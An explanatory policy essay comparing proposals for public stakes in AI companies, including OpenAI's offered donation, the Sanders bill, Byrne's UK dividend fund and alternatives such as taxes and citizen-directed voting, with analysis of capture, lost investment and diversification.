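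OpenAI has since discussed a more specific proposal with the White House. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that it offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its stock to start such a fund, after more than a year of talks. In early July a person familiar with the proposal called the conversations "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give similar stakes. A deal would probably need an act of Congress.

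Handing out the whole 5% stake would give each American only about $125, once. The stake would also give the public very little control, because the OpenAI Foundation alone chooses the company's directors.

OpenAI might gain more from the gift than it gives up. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Suppose OpenAI expected strict regulation to reduce its value by 20%. Giving away 5% would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such regulation by about 25 percentage points. OpenAI could benefit in this way even if it is sincere about sharing its gains.

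### Trump's plans and Anthropic's

Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Hale's headline (2026) quotes his view of what a stake would do for Americans: *'It would make 'em rich'*. Munis cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund for the shares, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

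In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, without mentioning AI. An executive order cannot create one, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). The administration has instead bought stakes in individual companies. It took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Axios reports that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026. That was one lucky purchase during a boom in chip stocks, so it is weak evidence of how later purchases would perform.

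Anthropic has suggested a sovereign wealth fund too. The findings in Sanders's bill quote Anthropic's hope that such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as share wealth, which implies some public control. Axios quotes a later Anthropic paper that supports "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. People would own assets before AI cut their wages, rather than apply for benefits afterwards. But Tech Times reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan for companies to donate shares. Sanders cites both companies as supporters of the general idea, though neither had offered close to half its stock.

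### Byrne's fund in Britain

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wants the state to bargain for a stake instead of taxing companies to get one. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would own part of what private companies build with public help, which could be money, data or, most valuably, electricity. The committee heard that firms such as Microsoft were getting dates as late as 2033 to connect data centres to the grid. A company might willingly give up a few percent of a project to start it years earlier.

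This design answers one complaint about Sanders's bill, because companies can refuse the deal. The state also has a clear claim to a return when it supplies something scarce. In *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, Byrne argues that AI fortunes will depend on public research, public data and workers' willingness to adopt the technology. Byrne also cites a poll in which only 7% of Britons expected society to share the benefits fairly.

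The fund Byrne would build on is small, though. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched the Sovereign AI fund on April 16 (Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). It has £500 million and invests £1 million to £10 million in each start-up, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The £500 million is about £7 for each person in Britain, so a 5% annual payout would be roughly 36p each.

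Britain also has few large AI companies to own. The New Statesman argues that the country therefore cannot even begin the American debate about public ownership. Britain does have data centres, but the value of a stake in a foreign company's British data centre depends on how much profit the company chooses to report there. If the parent company charges its British branch high fees for software, the branch may report almost no profit. The government could avoid this by taking a fixed rent, or shares in the parent.

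Byrne's fund was still a backbencher's proposal in the autumn, but the idea of taking public stakes in technology firms has support beyond him. In October a parliamentary committee urged the government to take stakes in those that receive public money (Woollacott, 2026, *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms*).

| Plan | Income | Ownership | Control | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
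| Windfall Clause | Gifts if profits become enormous | None | None | Academic proposal |
| Sanders bill | Up to about $1,000 a year each | Half of each large AI company, through the state | A commission votes the shares | Introduced in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Payments from a diversified fund | Collective, of unknown size | Undecided | Discussion paper |
| OpenAI's donated stake | About $6 a year each | 1% to 5% of OpenAI | Almost none | Preliminary talks in July |
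| Trump's public stakes | Undecided | Through the state or children's accounts | Undecided | Public remarks |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Returns on each person's account | Individual | Undecided | Policy idea |
| Byrne's dividend fund | A share of gains from projects with public help | Collective, through the state | Undecided | An MP's proposal |

### Capture and conflicts of interest

People would have a strong incentive to seek control of a commission that voted half the shares in every large AI company. The American Action Forum warns that politicians would use it to reward friends and punish enemies, and that the companies would use their new ties to government to win contracts and keep out competitors.

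The Sanders bill has some protection against this. Commissioners would publish their votes every quarter, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But federal law gives members of the Federal Trade Commission the same protection from removal, and Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025 without alleging any of these grounds. The dismissals led to a Supreme Court case over whether such protections are constitutional.

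The appointment rules offer less protection against one-party control than they appear to. Sanders's office describes the lists of nominees as bipartisan, but the two officials who write them each belong to the party that leads their chamber. For some lists, they must consult the other party, but it has no veto. A party that led both chambers would control all seven lists, and the president could fill the three seats its members can't hold with sympathetic independents. Since the bill doesn't stagger the five-year terms, all seven seats could also fall vacant at the same time. Staggering the terms and letting the minority party write three of the lists would make it harder for one party to gain control.

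Supporters can reply that a small group already controls each of these companies and that voters can't remove it. This is a good argument for some public control, but it is less persuasive as a defence of one commission for the whole industry, because a party that captured the commission would gain influence over every company, whereas Musk controls one.

DeHaven's main objection, quoted by Leddy, is that a government cannot neutrally regulate companies it owns, since it also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". Axios raises the same concern about OpenAI's offer, because officials were deciding when OpenAI could release its models.

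The government already has a financial interest in these companies through taxes. It collects 21 cents in corporate tax on each extra dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake would give it a claim on another 4 cents, while a 50% stake would add 39.5 cents, bringing its total to about 60 cents. By this measure, OpenAI's gift would change the government's incentives very little, while Sanders's bill would nearly triple its interest in the companies' profits.

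A dividend would also give voters a reason to oppose safety rules. If delaying a dangerous model cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, everyone's payment could fall by about $100. Sanders's commission would have a legal duty to put safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, but the politicians who appoint it would hear complaints from people whose payments had shrunk. Norway faced a mild version of this problem with its wealth fund's ethical exclusions.

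### Lost investment

American Action Forum also expects the bill to slow innovation. Most of that risk comes from arithmetic, and the rest comes from directors who are free to sacrifice profits.

Suppose a company under the Sanders bill is worth $200 million, half of it owned by the public fund, and raises $20 million from new investors. The company is now worth $220 million. Because it must give the fund matching shares, the fund still owns half, now worth $110 million, and has gained $10 million without paying anything. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $20 million they paid, so the $10 million comes from the existing private owners. In effect, the public takes half of the money a company raises by selling shares. Half of the $117 billion that Anthropic raised in November would have been about $58 billion.

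Companies could get around this by borrowing, or by reinvesting their profits, in which case the fund would bear half the cost and receive half the gain. But young AI companies have few profits to reinvest, and lenders are wary of them.

The tax could discourage investment in start-ups that had not yet reached the $200 million threshold. For example, investors might expect a venture that costs $60 million to be worth $100 million, after allowing for the chance of failure. If they expected to lose half of that when the company crossed the threshold, they would be paying $60 million for something worth $50 million, so they would not fund it. A company near the threshold might also turn customers away, because $1 more in sales could cost its owners half the business.

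Sanders could argue that AI developers owe the public for the books, code and conversations they used in training, and that the shares are payment for them. That may justify taking shares from companies that have already succeeded and built their data centres, but it wouldn't make investors more willing to fund new ones. A tax that rose gradually with sales and exempted newly raised money would deter less investment. The government could also buy the shares at the market price, which wouldn't deter investment, but they would cost $7 trillion, more than it collects in taxes in a year.

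### Betting on one industry

Futurism objects that OpenAI's plan would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The objection is stronger against Sanders's fund, which would hold only technology assets. The usual answer is to diversify, as OpenAI's proposed fund would.

There is a case for a fund that owns mostly AI, however, because AI stock works a little like insurance for people who live on wages. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares will fall but people will still have their jobs. If AI replaces their jobs and makes its owners rich, the shares will rise just as people need the income.

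A public stake in AI developers fails as insurance if AI takes people's jobs but the developers make little money from it. This could easily happen if cheap open-weight models drove prices down and the profits went to other industries. A fund that owned shares in every industry would still pay out, but spreading the same money over thousands of companies would leave it, like Norway's fund, with little control over any of them. A country that wants both insurance and control might need two funds.

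### Other designs

Taxes are the simplest alternative. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Paying everyone $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion annually, about two-thirds of what the federal corporate income tax raised in 2024, so it would need a large new tax. A tax would at least bring in cash, and the government would not have to decide how to vote, as a shareholder, on a chief executive's pay.

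In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported on a House proposal sponsored by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would tax large AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and the rate would rise automatically with unemployment. The money would create jobs in construction, child care and elder care. The plan would give people no ownership of AI, but it might preserve some of the influence that comes from work, since a strike by carers would still cause disruption. Because the increase is automatic, Congress would not have to pass a new tax during a crisis, when AI companies might be richer and harder to resist, though it could still vote to cancel the increase.

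Personal accounts of the kind Bessent and Anthropic favour give each person a claim that a legislature can't quietly redirect to the general budget. The Russian vouchers show the danger of letting poor people sell such claims immediately. Trump Accounts prevent this by locking up the money until the child turns 18, and they invest in broad funds of American shares. But families can add their own money, so rich children will end up with far more, and the companies that run the funds normally cast the shareholder votes.

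Citizens could direct those votes themselves. Some large fund managers already let investors choose among voting policies, and a public fund could do the same. The way the fund turns citizens' choices into votes would make a big difference. Suppose a public fund holds half of a company's votes and citizens favour removing the chief executive by 60% to 40%. If the fund divides its votes in that proportion, 30% of all votes go to removal and 20% go against, and the private owners can save the executive by 70% to 30%. If the fund casts all its votes for the side that most citizens chose, the private owners can at most tie the vote.

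Few people will want to study hundreds of company resolutions. A randomly chosen panel, paid for its time and given access to experts, could do it for them. No president would appoint its members, and lobbyists could not cultivate them in advance because nobody would know who they were. The officials who wrote the panel's briefing papers would still have a lot of influence, and the panel would have to keep company secrets. The panel seems best suited to a few large decisions a year, such as electing directors, with professionals handling the rest.

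In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share Bernie Sanders's worry about concentrated power but prefer another remedy. They have long argued for public AI, meaning models that governments or universities build and let anyone use, such as Apertus, which Swiss universities released in 2025. A public model gives citizens some control over what it will and won't do, without a fight over private property. But it pays no dividend, and the state would have to spend heavily to keep it anywhere near the best commercial models.

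Competition law would tackle concentrated ownership directly, by blocking mergers and breaking up companies that have too much of the market. It can conflict with a public fund, because a monopoly's shares are worth more. Suppose an AI company without rivals raises its prices by $100 a year for every citizen. A fund that owns half the company could return at most $50 of that to each citizen, while a competitor would have saved them the whole $100. But lower prices are of limited use to someone who has lost her wages and has no other income.
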